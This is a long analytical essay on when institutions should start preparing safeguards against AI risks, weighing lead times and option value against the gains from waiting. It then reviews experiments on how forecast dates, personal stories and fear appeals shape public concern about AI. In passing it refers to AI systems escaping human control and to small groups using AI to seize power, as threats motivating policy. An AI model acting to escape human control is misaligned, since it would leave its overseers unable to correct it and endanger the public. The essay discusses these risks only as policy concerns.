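Let F(t) be the probability that the safeguard will be needed within t years, and let L be its lead time in years. The chance that it won't be ready when needed is F(L) if work starts today and F(L + w) if work starts w years from now, so waiting raises that chance by F(L + w) − F(L).

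Suppose the harm has a 5% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not already arrived, so that F(t) = 1 − 0.95^t. If a safeguard takes six years to prepare and work starts now, the chance that the harm arrives before the safeguard is ready is 26.5%. Waiting two years raises that chance to 33.7%. Starting now therefore reduces the risk by about seven percentage points, but a large risk remains.

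If the yearly chance is constant, the agency faces the same choice after each delay that passes without incident. After the first two years, its chance of being unready is again 26.5% if it starts and 33.7% if it waits another two years. An official who accepted the seven-point increase the first time has the same reason to accept it again, unless the wait has produced something useful. But measured from the beginning, five such delays raise the chance of being unready to 56%. A present-biased agency could therefore end up delaying for ten years, even if none of its members would have approved a ten-year delay at the start.

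The risk added by waiting depends on the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, or about 2.1% a year if the yearly chance is constant. At that rate, the same two-year wait raises the chance of being unready from 12.0% to 15.7%, about half the increase under the previous forecast.

Waiting can also make little difference when the harm is expected very soon. If it were certain to arrive by mid-2028, a six-year safeguard begun in late 2026 would be four years late, and delaying its start until 2028 would not change readiness. Someone with this forecast would do better to look for safeguards that take a year, or for ways to slow AI development to allow time for the longer ones. Waiting matters most when much of the probability of harm falls between the date a safeguard would be finished if started now and the date it would be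 finished if started later. A long lead time raises the chance of being unready in every case, but it does not by itself mean that waiting would add much to that chance.

Lead times can also be shortened. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but in 2020 governments and companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year by running stages in parallel and paying for factories before the trials had finished. If spending more can speed up the work in an emergency, an institution can start later. This works less well for safeguards whose steps have to happen in order. A government cannot train inspectors in a method that nobody has invented, and increasing one country's budget may not make other countries negotiate faster.

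### What waiting can buy

Waiting is valuable when an action cannot be undone and the institution expects to learn something that might change its mind. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, which can be done later but is hard to reverse. They showed that if information about the benefits will arrive, even someone with no aversion to risk should require a larger expected gain than usual before developing. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

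Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give a numerical example in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can build a factory for $1,600 that makes one item a year, for ever. The item sells for $200 this year. From next year it will sell for either $300 or $100 permanently, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, it expects revenue worth $2,200 and a profit of $600. If it waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen, and its expected profit is worth $773 today. The firm gains $173 by waiting, because it avoids being stuck with a factory whose product sells for $100.

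The same reasoning can favour postponing a safeguard that would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The safeguard in the earlier example has a lead time of six years, with a 5% yearly chance of arrival. It costs 10, its design has a 60% chance of working, and two years of research would show whether it does. If the government starts now, it spends 10 and has a 44.1% chance of preventing the harm (0.6 × 0.735). If it waits for the research, it builds only a design that works, so it expects to spend 6, but its chance of preventing the harm falls to 39.8%. Waiting therefore saves 4 on average but lowers the chance of preventing the harm by 4.3 percentage points.

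Leaving aside discounting and the money saved if the harm arrives during the wait, the government should wait if the harm is smaller than about 93 and start now if it is larger. Starting now is better than never building the safeguard if the harm is above about 23. Between 23 and 93, a government would therefore be right to delay a safeguard even though its expected benefit exceeds its cost. For a harm hundreds of times as large as the safeguard's cost, the research would have to save far more money, or make the safeguard far more effective, to justify a two-year delay.

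The government could also begin the first two years of work on the safeguard while the research is under way, and abandon the project if the design fails. If that stage costs only 1, the government expects to spend 6.4 and keeps the full 44.1% chance of preventing the harm. That is 0.4 more than it would expect to spend by waiting, but it avoids the whole loss of protection that waiting causes. Institutions often debate whether to act or wait when they could begin the slow, cheap part of the work at once. Some safeguards are harder to divide this way, such as a ban on training large models, which imposes most of its burden as soon as it takes effect.

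Option value can favour either acting or waiting, because both can be irreversible. An argument that relies on it therefore has to count the losses from each. Money spent on an inspectorate that turns out to be useless cannot be recovered, which gives a government reason to hold back. But a company also has reason to delay releasing a model, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Pindyck discussed the same tension in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), where money sunk in pollution controls favours waiting and lasting environmental damage favours early action.

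Freeman and Groom favour this approach over standard discounting for irreversible effects such as extinction and lock-in. Their passage is about the environment, but the same reasoning applies to AI. A discount rate weights an outcome by its date and does not by itself count the value of being able to reverse a decision.

### Learning late and changing course early

In the safeguard example, the cost was still 10 after two years of waiting. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives a reason to expect it to rise. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

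If dependence on AI raised the safeguard's cost from 10 to 15 during the wait, the government would expect to spend 9 after waiting instead of 6. Waiting would then save only 1, even though the research would be just as informative, and the level of harm above which an immediate start is better would fall from 93 to about 23.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the dilemma. For AI, a temporary licence is easier to correct than a permanent one, and a company can withdraw a model it offers through its own servers but not one it has published. But companies may not invest in safety equipment if they expect the rule requiring it to lapse, and if a government keeps all its rules temporary, opponents get regular chances to remove them.

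The dilemma is less severe where institutions can learn before a technology spreads. For example, researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. But some of AI's effects, such as those on wages or trust in the news, are much harder to observe in a laboratory.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers which kinds of work are worth doing early. His main reason for working later is what he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a threat long before it arrives cannot see its details, and they may solve a problem that never comes up. Someone designing controls for advanced AI in the 1980s might have built them for hand-written logical rules and later found them of little use for neural networks.

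But Ord argues that several kinds of work do more good when they come early. One is course setting, since a field or an industry is easier to steer before its direction is set. Another is self-improvement, such as learning skills that will be useful for the rest of a career. A third is growth, because people who join an effort early can bring in others. If a research community doubled every five years by training new members, one extra researcher today would mean four in ten years. Ord's reasoning therefore favours training, institution-building and broad changes of direction when a threat is distant, and detailed technical work when it is close.

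This reasoning gives institutions a more useful rule than acting or waiting, but the rule depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, a doctoral programme that opens in 2027 will produce no graduates in time, but if it arrives in 2045, a programme that opens now could train several generations of researchers. When the date is uncertain, institutions have some reason to favour preparing for early arrival, as Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), because only people working today can do that, while people in the 2030s will also be able to help with a threat in 2045. This preference should be limited, since work aimed at an early threat may also have less time to succeed.

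### The case for waiting on AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give one of the most developed arguments against drastic early measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They liken AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies, and reject the idea that it will soon become an independent superintelligence. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. A model may improve in months while a hospital takes years to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for errors and reorganise its work. Similarly, factories gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them around it, which took decades.

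If they are right, F(t) rises slowly for harms that require society to hand over important work to AI. Institutions would see smaller failures first and could respond to them. Waiting would also produce useful information, since companies would be using AI in many settings and regulators could compare the results.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that early restrictions can be dangerous. Keeping powerful AI in very few hands, which some people favour as protection against misuse, would concentrate power and leave fewer outsiders able to find flaws or build defences. If the few protected systems then failed, society would be more exposed. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify such a policy. Applied to the safeguard example, their view is that the design may do harm as well as fail, which would make the research far more valuable than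 a saving of 4.

*AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments fund research on AI risks, monitor how people use AI and where it fails, and strengthen society's ability to absorb harm whatever its source, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks. Many of these measures take a long time to put in place, and governments could start them now without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. The paper's argument therefore gives a minister a reason to postpone a ban, but not to postpone incident reporting.

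The argument is weakest for harms that do not depend on wide adoption. A small group could use a model to attack a power grid while most companies were still running pilot projects, and an AI developer could lose control of a system used only in its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure, matter more than the model's abilities, and that developers and users have many ways to keep control, including audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. But these defences have to be ready in time, so the reply supports starting work on them and does not remove the problem of lead time.

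Faster progress in AI does not refute their view either. Todd's comparison showed that most forecasters underestimated the pace over 18 months, but forecasters can be wrong about AI's abilities without being wrong about its adoption. Evidence that important organisations were handing over decisions to AI quickly, and with few checks, would count against their view more directly, as would serious harm from systems that hardly anyone had adopted.

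### Preparations that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast much faster change. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. A law that takes five years to pass would then arrive after the equivalent of fifty years of change. They expect many problems besides loss of control, including new weapons, seizures of power by small groups, disputes over resources in space and questions about the moral status of digital minds.

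Such rapid progress gives institutions a new reason to wait, because capable AI systems could soon help solve these problems. A question that would take a team of human scholars ten years might take AI systems a few weeks. Human work on it today would then add little, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems until that help is available.

One objection to leaving every decision until advanced AI can help is that some will have to be made before then. If a small group can use AI to take control of a country, an AI adviser that becomes available a year later will be no use to the people who have lost power. Other opportunities may close as the stakes become clearer. Today, no government or company knows whether it will lead in advanced AI, so each has some reason to accept an agreement that would share power and benefits widely. If they wait until one of them is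 clearly ahead, the leader will have much less to gain from signing, and agreement will be harder to reach.

This differs from ordinary option value, where more information can't hurt a single decision-maker because they are free to ignore it. Two homeowners can insure each other against fire only while neither knows whose house will burn. Waiting until the facts are clear is meant to keep options open, but it can make agreements of this kind impossible.

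The argument relies on a burst of progress that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely, and an agreement signed before anyone knows who will lead has value only if the eventual leader keeps to it. Early negotiators may also divide up the wrong resources or give rights to the wrong bodies because of the nearsightedness that Ord described. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case is more persuasive for general arrangements, such as ways to prevent any one group from controlling the most capable systems, than for detailed rules about technologies that do not yet exist.

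A government can start some of this work before deciding which forecast is right. Both *AI as Normal Technology* and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* give it reasons to train officials to understand AI and to find out what the most capable systems can do. The two disagree more about measures with large immediate costs or lasting effects on who controls AI. A government that delays those measures should be able to say what evidence it is waiting for, when it expects to have it, and how likely it is that the opportunity to act will have passed by then.

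## Experiments that make future risks seem nearer

Campaigners who think governments are waiting too long on AI often try to make the danger feel closer by publicising forecasts with early dates or telling vivid stories about what could happen. To change what people want from governments, a forecast or story has to raise concern, and that concern has to raise policy support. In experiments so far, stories have fairly reliably made risks feel closer, early dates have had little effect, and policy support has risen in some cases but not others.

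### Changing the date

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how the predicted arrival date of AI affects people's views of it. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read that job-threatening "transformative AI" would arrive, each given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no date. The texts described experts who thought AI could replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

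Earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about which date caused the worry. UC Merced reports both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the 2060 date caused more worry than the 2026 one. These accounts do not establish that late dates worry people more than early ones, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups differ very little. The paper's abstract does not claim that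 late dates cause more worry. If the groups were equal in size, with about 610 people each, the experiment would very likely have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two dates but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

The worry was about losing a job within the next decade, according to ScienceBlog. Someone who learns in 2024 that AI will take jobs in 2060 has no new reason to worry about the years before 2034. If the 2060 text raised that worry, it probably did so by getting people to think about AI and jobs at all. This may also explain the combined effect of the three texts.

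Participants may also not have believed the dates. Those who read them hardly changed their own estimates of when AI would take jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 seemed more credible than 2026, but they did not test credibility separately. Doubt was reasonable, since in March 2024 the earliest date implied an upheaval in most professions within three years. The experiment shows that reading a forecast does little to change opinion, but people who came to expect AI to take their jobs soon might still want different policies.

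Early dates may surprise fewer people now than they did in 2024. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that American workers, on average, see a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. A minority with very high estimates could account for much of that average.

Even people who believe a forecast with an early date may have good reasons not to want more of these policies. Retraining takes time and is of little use if AI will soon do the new job too. Support for a universal basic income depends partly on views about tax and welfare, which a forecast does not affect. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three experiments Zhang ran before ChatGPT existed, in which telling people about workplace automation did not increase support for policies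 to prepare workers for it.

All of this research concerns job loss, and people may respond differently to the date of a catastrophe. A government can compensate workers after they lose their jobs, so voters can wait to see what happens. It cannot compensate people after humans lose control of AI, so an early date is a stronger reason to act. But people may find an early date even harder to believe for human extinction, because it is less familiar than job loss. Researchers could test this by giving people accounts of a catastrophe that differ only in the date, and asking each person whether they believe the account.

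### Making a scenario personal

A story can make a risk feel closer even if its expected date stays the same. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that helps people write about what their own lives would be like after something goes wrong. Participants describe their circumstances, and language models then write an opening scene, predict how the event would affect them and plan a plot. Participants continue the story, and whenever they pause, the program suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore.

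In the first experiment, which had 1,007 participants, one group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. In the second, which had 894, one group spent about seven minutes writing about a cyberattack that disabled satellites and disrupted their day. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read a story written by an expert, about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy in the first experiment and about a satellite attack in the second. The other used the program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

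The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations. The approximate figures in the last row are the second row minus the first.

| Comparison | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: attitudes | Satellite security: closeness | Satellite security: attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story against expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Personal story against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
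| Expert-written story against unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Personal stories made the issue feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but they raised support for satellite security far more than support for science funding. The expert-written stories made both issues feel closer by about half a standard deviation, yet hardly changed people's support for either policy. Feeling closer to a risk is therefore not always enough to change someone's view of a policy.

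These experiments measured closeness by asking participants how relevant an issue was to their lives and how easily they could imagine its effects, including whether they could "clearly imagine" being personally affected by cuts to science funding. This is also different from how near in time the effects feel. People who have just spent six minutes imagining such effects are likely to agree that they can, regardless of when they think the effects might happen. The biggest gains were at the bottom of the scale, with fewer people feeling that the issue had almost nothing to do with them.

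Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes to science funding changed less because people already had firmer opinions about it. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years. Ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding, compared with 0.7% for satellite security. The personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert-written one did among people who knew little about science funding, but made almost no difference among those who knew more.

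However, the researchers also changed the questions. In the first experiment, they asked how much people had benefited from American science and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. Writing about a long wait for a doctor does not obviously make people feel they have benefited from science, and few people know what share of the budget is reasonable. In the second, they asked more directly about spending priorities and about voting against politicians who cut satellite security.

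The remedy was also clearer in some stories than in others. Better security is an obvious answer to an attack on satellites. In the science experiment, some participants accepted that people may wait a long time for a specialist but did not believe that cuts to science funding were the reason. Similarly, a reader may find a story about an AI catastrophe frightening and still doubt that a licensing law would prevent the disaster.

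Vivid details gave participants more to doubt. Of the substantive complaints about the satellite exercise, 37% were about implausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Attitudes still changed by a large amount on average. Other participants focused on their own predicament instead of the policy. For example, someone who imagines an AI system emptying their bank account may think about passwords rather than how governments should regulate AI developers.

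Few people have settled views on how to prevent loss of control of AI, so personal stories might change attitudes on this issue as much as they did on satellite security. But AI is in the news far more than satellites are, and opinions about it may become firmer and more partisan. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured attitudes immediately after the writing task, so the change may have been temporary.

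### Whether closeness caused the change

Ashkinaze and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much the stories changed attitudes by making the issue feel closer. The personal story about science funding raised closeness by 0.80 compared with unrelated writing, and each standard deviation of closeness was associated with about 0.41 more support. The estimated effect through closeness is the product of these two numbers, 0.33.

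Only the 0.80 is a causal estimate, because the researchers randomly assigned which story each person wrote. The 0.41 is a correlation, since they did not randomly assign how close people felt to the issue. Someone who already values science may both want more funding and see cuts as relevant to their own life. Or a person may first decide that science funding matters and then report feeling closer to the issue. Participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting after writing the story, so their answers do not show which came first.

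The result for science funding is a good reason for caution. The estimated effect through closeness (0.33) is more than three times the story's total effect on attitudes (0.10). Either the story also reduced support by about 0.23 in some other way, perhaps by making people think about their own problems instead of the policy, or the analysis overestimates the effect of closeness. The second explanation seems more likely, because the expert-written story also made science funding feel closer without raising support.

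The researchers also estimated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away the mediation result. In the science experiment, it would have to create a correlation of about 0.40 between the unexplained parts of closeness and support. For satellite security, the correlation would have to be 0.56 or 0.62, depending on the comparison group, so a hidden cause is a less convincing explanation there. But these estimates assume that closeness affects support and not the reverse. A stronger test would make people feel closer in several different ways and see whether support rose in proportion each time. Support did not rise in proportion with personal and expert-written stories.

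### Warnings about catastrophe

Some critics worry that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none.

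The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the increase of 0.31 points was not significant after correction for multiple tests. These ratings are judgements about what AI might do, so people could give higher ratings without feeling more apprehensive.

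Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that existential headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly increased ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms. In the second, they lowered ratings of how serious the harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third and largest, the seriousness ratings were 0.11 points higher, which was not a significant difference.

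Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equally serious if they occurred. Gilardi took the difference in likelihood to mean that people worry much more about present risks, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. However, the likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so people who expect a catastrophe later would also have rated it unlikely.

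Participants using rating scales can rate every harm as serious without having to choose among them. A legislature with time for only one AI bill does have to choose, and warnings about extinction might still affect which bill it picks. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI policies in their earlier experiments, but their article focuses on each outcome's likelihood and impact, and on AI's capability to cause it.

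In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

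This method ranks messages against one another but does not measure how well any of them works. The lowest-ranked message could still persuade more people than no message would, and the highest-ranked might not lead anyone to contact a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so a single one can change a theme's position. Without a message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality, the mental health theme would have scored about zero instead of clearly below. The test also does not isolate the effect of time. Losing a job is nearer than extinction for most people, but it is also more familiar and easier to believe.

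Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates as well as researchers. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, and their stated aim is to mobilise the public to demand policies against AI risk. Before presenting the test, they argue at length that existential messages fail, and they say the results validate this view. But they also take existential risk seriously and say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find such warnings unpopular. An independent team could check the ranking by running the test with different wording.

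They hope that concern about jobs and children will lead to rules that also protect against catastrophe, but the message test does not measure whether it would. A parent who worries about chatbots may want age limits, which would do little to keep advanced AI under human control.

### From concern to policy support

People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat as political. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. This may be one reason Menon and Zhang's participants became more concerned without wanting more from the government.

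A much larger experiment did increase demand for government action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement about the economic effects of automation and AI, and a control group read nothing. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, while in the optimistic version the politician predicted growth and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined parts of both.

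In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. All three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts, even though the optimistic one reduced demand for intervention in general. People may have chosen more policies from the list simply because they had just read about the subject.

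The statements did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology. The pessimistic statement therefore seems to have increased demand for intervention by raising concern about other workers or the whole economy. This is evidence against the idea that people must feel personally close to a risk to support action on it.

Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign one of three petitions, and 45% of the control group said yes. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on this share, while the optimistic one reduced it by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore fits the results for the optimistic and balanced statements better than the result for the pessimistic one.

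Almost 43% of the whole sample said they were willing to sign the petition, but only about 3% signed it on Change.org. Some of this gap may be because the survey company allowed the link to the petition only at the end of the questionnaire. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they cannot tell whether the warning affected who signed.

The effects on policy views also seem to have faded. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in demand for intervention (p = 0.80). With an average of about 750 people in each group, they could have missed an effect half as large as the original. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had also given people other things to think about. Still, legislators often take years to pass a law, so a brief rise in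 concern may be over before they vote.

A gap between concern and policy support is not by itself evidence of bias. Someone can worry about AI and oppose a new inspectorate because they doubt that it would work or do not trust the government to run it. Others may already support the policy, so greater concern would not change their position. People with present bias would instead favour a costly rule that starts in five years but keep opposing the same rule when it would start at once. Researchers could look for this pattern by randomly varying a rule's starting date while keeping its content and the forecast of harm the same.

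### How far the climate evidence carries over

Researchers have studied psychological distance in much more depth for climate change than for AI risks. Many have assumed that people fail to act because they think climate change will affect only remote places in the far future. *Climate Change From a Distance* (2019) cites several studies in which people who felt climate change was more distant were less concerned about it, though concern may itself make it feel closer.

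Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) systematically reviewed the literature in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found that most people in opinion polls already saw climate change as happening now and close by. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer did not reliably lead people to do more.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* (2023) reports a German online experiment that found this effect, but notes that earlier experiments on physical and social distance had mixed results. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* describes a much larger study, which tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The intervention that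 made climate change feel closer did the most to strengthen belief that it threatens society, while one that encouraged a sense of continuity between generations did the most to increase policy support.

The best of 11 interventions may still have a small effect, but van Valkengoed and colleagues' negative conclusion now looks too strong as a claim about belief in the threat. It is better supported for action, where the evidence remains mixed. The large study also gives campaigners a reason to test messages' effects on policy support directly, since the message that most strengthens belief in a threat may not win the most support for a law.

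Effect sizes from climate research are a poor guide to AI. If most people already feel that climate change is close, messages have little room to make it feel closer, whereas harms from advanced AI have yet to happen. Many people also have long-standing views on climate policy, which may be harder to change. Both differences suggest that making AI risks feel closer could have a larger effect. But the effect could also be smaller, because climate campaigners can point to floods and heatwaves that have already happened, while loss of control of AI has no precedent.

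Climate researchers have also often varied physical distance, for example by describing effects in a participant's own region. A global AI catastrophe would affect every region, so campaigners could not describe a local version and would mainly have to make it seem nearer in time or more likely. Menon and Zhang's experiment is therefore more informative for them than one about local flooding, even though it was about jobs and its participants may not have believed the dates.

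## Whether safety work depends on apprehension

The experiments with early dates and personal stories tested members of the public, who have little say in what an AI company researches or a foundation funds. A much smaller group of people do, fund or direct safety work, which is research and engineering to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. One might think that they, too, have to feel afraid before they will do enough, and that remote harms get too little safety work because such harms arouse little feeling.

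Fear seems to fade as harms get further away in time. It is less clear how much precaution depends on fear, particularly among professionals whose job is to protect other people. Even if fear does fade and precaution does depend on it, it follows only that distant harms get less work than near ones. Whether they get too little work depends on lead times and on what institutions can learn by waiting.

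### Fear as a danger approaches

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that people respond to a risk by judging its likelihood and severity and also by feeling afraid, and that when the two conflict, the fear often determines what they do. Fear depends on things that barely affect the judgement, such as how vividly a person can imagine the outcome and how soon it will come. In one experiment they describe, people waited 3, 6 or 12 minutes for an electric shock, and those with the longest wait had the lowest average heart rate. In another, a researcher offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the time came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds.

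Results over a week may not hold over several decades. But the review of 230 effects on emotion also found that a distant perspective weakens feeling, so a researcher who expects a catastrophe in 2045 probably feels less about it than about a deadline this week.

The students who had promised to tell a joke were afraid of telling it, which complicates the argument. If a company has promised to delay any model that fails a safety test, what it fears as the decision approaches may be the delay itself, because customers could leave for a rival. That fear would work against safety, and it would grow as the decision got closer.

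Fear also responds poorly to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid losing $20 and to avoid a brief, painful shock. As the probability rose from 1% to 99%, the amount rose from $1 to $18 for the $20 loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. A foundation that based its budget on apprehension might spend nearly as much on a 1% risk of catastrophe as on a 20% risk. It could easily fund too much safety work on a vivid but improbable harm.

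### Precaution without fear

Some of the evidence that fear helps people plan comes from a card game. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but sometimes brought losses so large that players who kept choosing them lost money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex understood the game and wanted to win, but they returned to the risky decks sooner after a loss than healthy players did, and often went bankrupt. Unlike the patients, healthy players showed signs of arousal in their skin just before they drew from a risky deck.

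Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the brain damage may have impaired other abilities too. They also point out that different decks would have reversed the result. Fear makes people cautious whether or not caution is a good idea, so if the risky decks had paid better on average, the healthy players would still have avoided them and the patients would have won more.

Apprehension may matter less when people decide for someone else. In a 1995 study by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman, anxious people made more cautious choices for themselves, but their anxiety was unrelated to the choices they made for a hypothetical other person. An AI catastrophe would endanger grant-makers and heads of safety teams too, but they make many of their work decisions on behalf of others. If the result carries over, fear would affect a grant-maker's grants less than her personal decisions, though choices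 made for a hypothetical person are weak evidence about how foundations behave.

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) argues that worry drives decisions about risk and that people who feel no alarm take no precautions. But she also says that climate scientists took global warming more seriously than most people did because some of them had seen its effects in the Arctic or the Pacific, they had better information, and their training led them to rely more on analysis. The last two reasons don't involve fear. AI researchers have similar training, so on Weber's account they could take a remote and abstract danger seriously without first being scared of it.

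### A duty to be afraid

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people should deliberately cultivate a fear of distant harms. In *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that earlier ethics assumed human actions have only short-range effects, and that because modern technology reaches much further, people have a duty to seek knowledge that matches their power. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he asked people to imagine the long-range effects of technology and then summon a fitting feeling. The fear will not come by itself, because the victims do not exist yet and nothing threatens the person imagining them.

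Jonas wanted people to feel apprehension for two reasons. First, he thought people recognise what they value more easily when they imagine losing it, so fear helps them work out what to protect. Someone who cannot describe a good future with advanced AI may still know at once that they don't want a future in which no human can overrule the AI. Second, he held that when a technology could end humanity, bad forecasts should count for more than good ones, because nobody has the right to risk everyone's existence for an improvement.

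This rule helps little when every option has a bad forecast, as when one official fears that AI will escape human control and another fears that a slowdown will let a dictatorship build it first. Jonas's claim that people's fear should match the danger is easier to defend. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* treats such claims as reasons for people to examine their feelings critically, and someone who does so might conclude that they are too frightened. But Jonas was making an ethical case, and he could be right about what people should feel even if fear does little to make them act.

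### What frightening messages achieve

Psychologists have tested whether fear makes people act, mostly in studies of public health. A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm of ignoring its advice, for example to stop smoking or use condoms. Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined more than a hundred articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), and a French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (2004), gives many of their results. In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok kept only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and efficacy, meaning people's belief that they can follow the advice and that it will work. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues assembled the largest collection of studies in *Appealing to Fear* (2015).

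| Review | Evidence | Effect of fear or threat | Part played by efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte | More than 100 articles | Correlations of 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behaviour (d of about 0.2 to 0.3) | Raised persuasion separately; no significant interaction with threat |
| *Threatening communication* | 6 studies | d = 0.31 when efficacy was high, no effect when it was low | d = 0.71 when threat was high, no effect when it was low |
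| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | d = 0.29 for attitudes, intentions and behaviour together | Effects larger with statements about efficacy; no backfire without them |

At d = 0.29, a randomly chosen person who received the frightening message would score higher than one who did not about 58% of the time. The effect is modest, and fear may not account for all of it. People also learn from a message about lung cancer that smoking is dangerous, which could persuade someone who stayed calm. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear.

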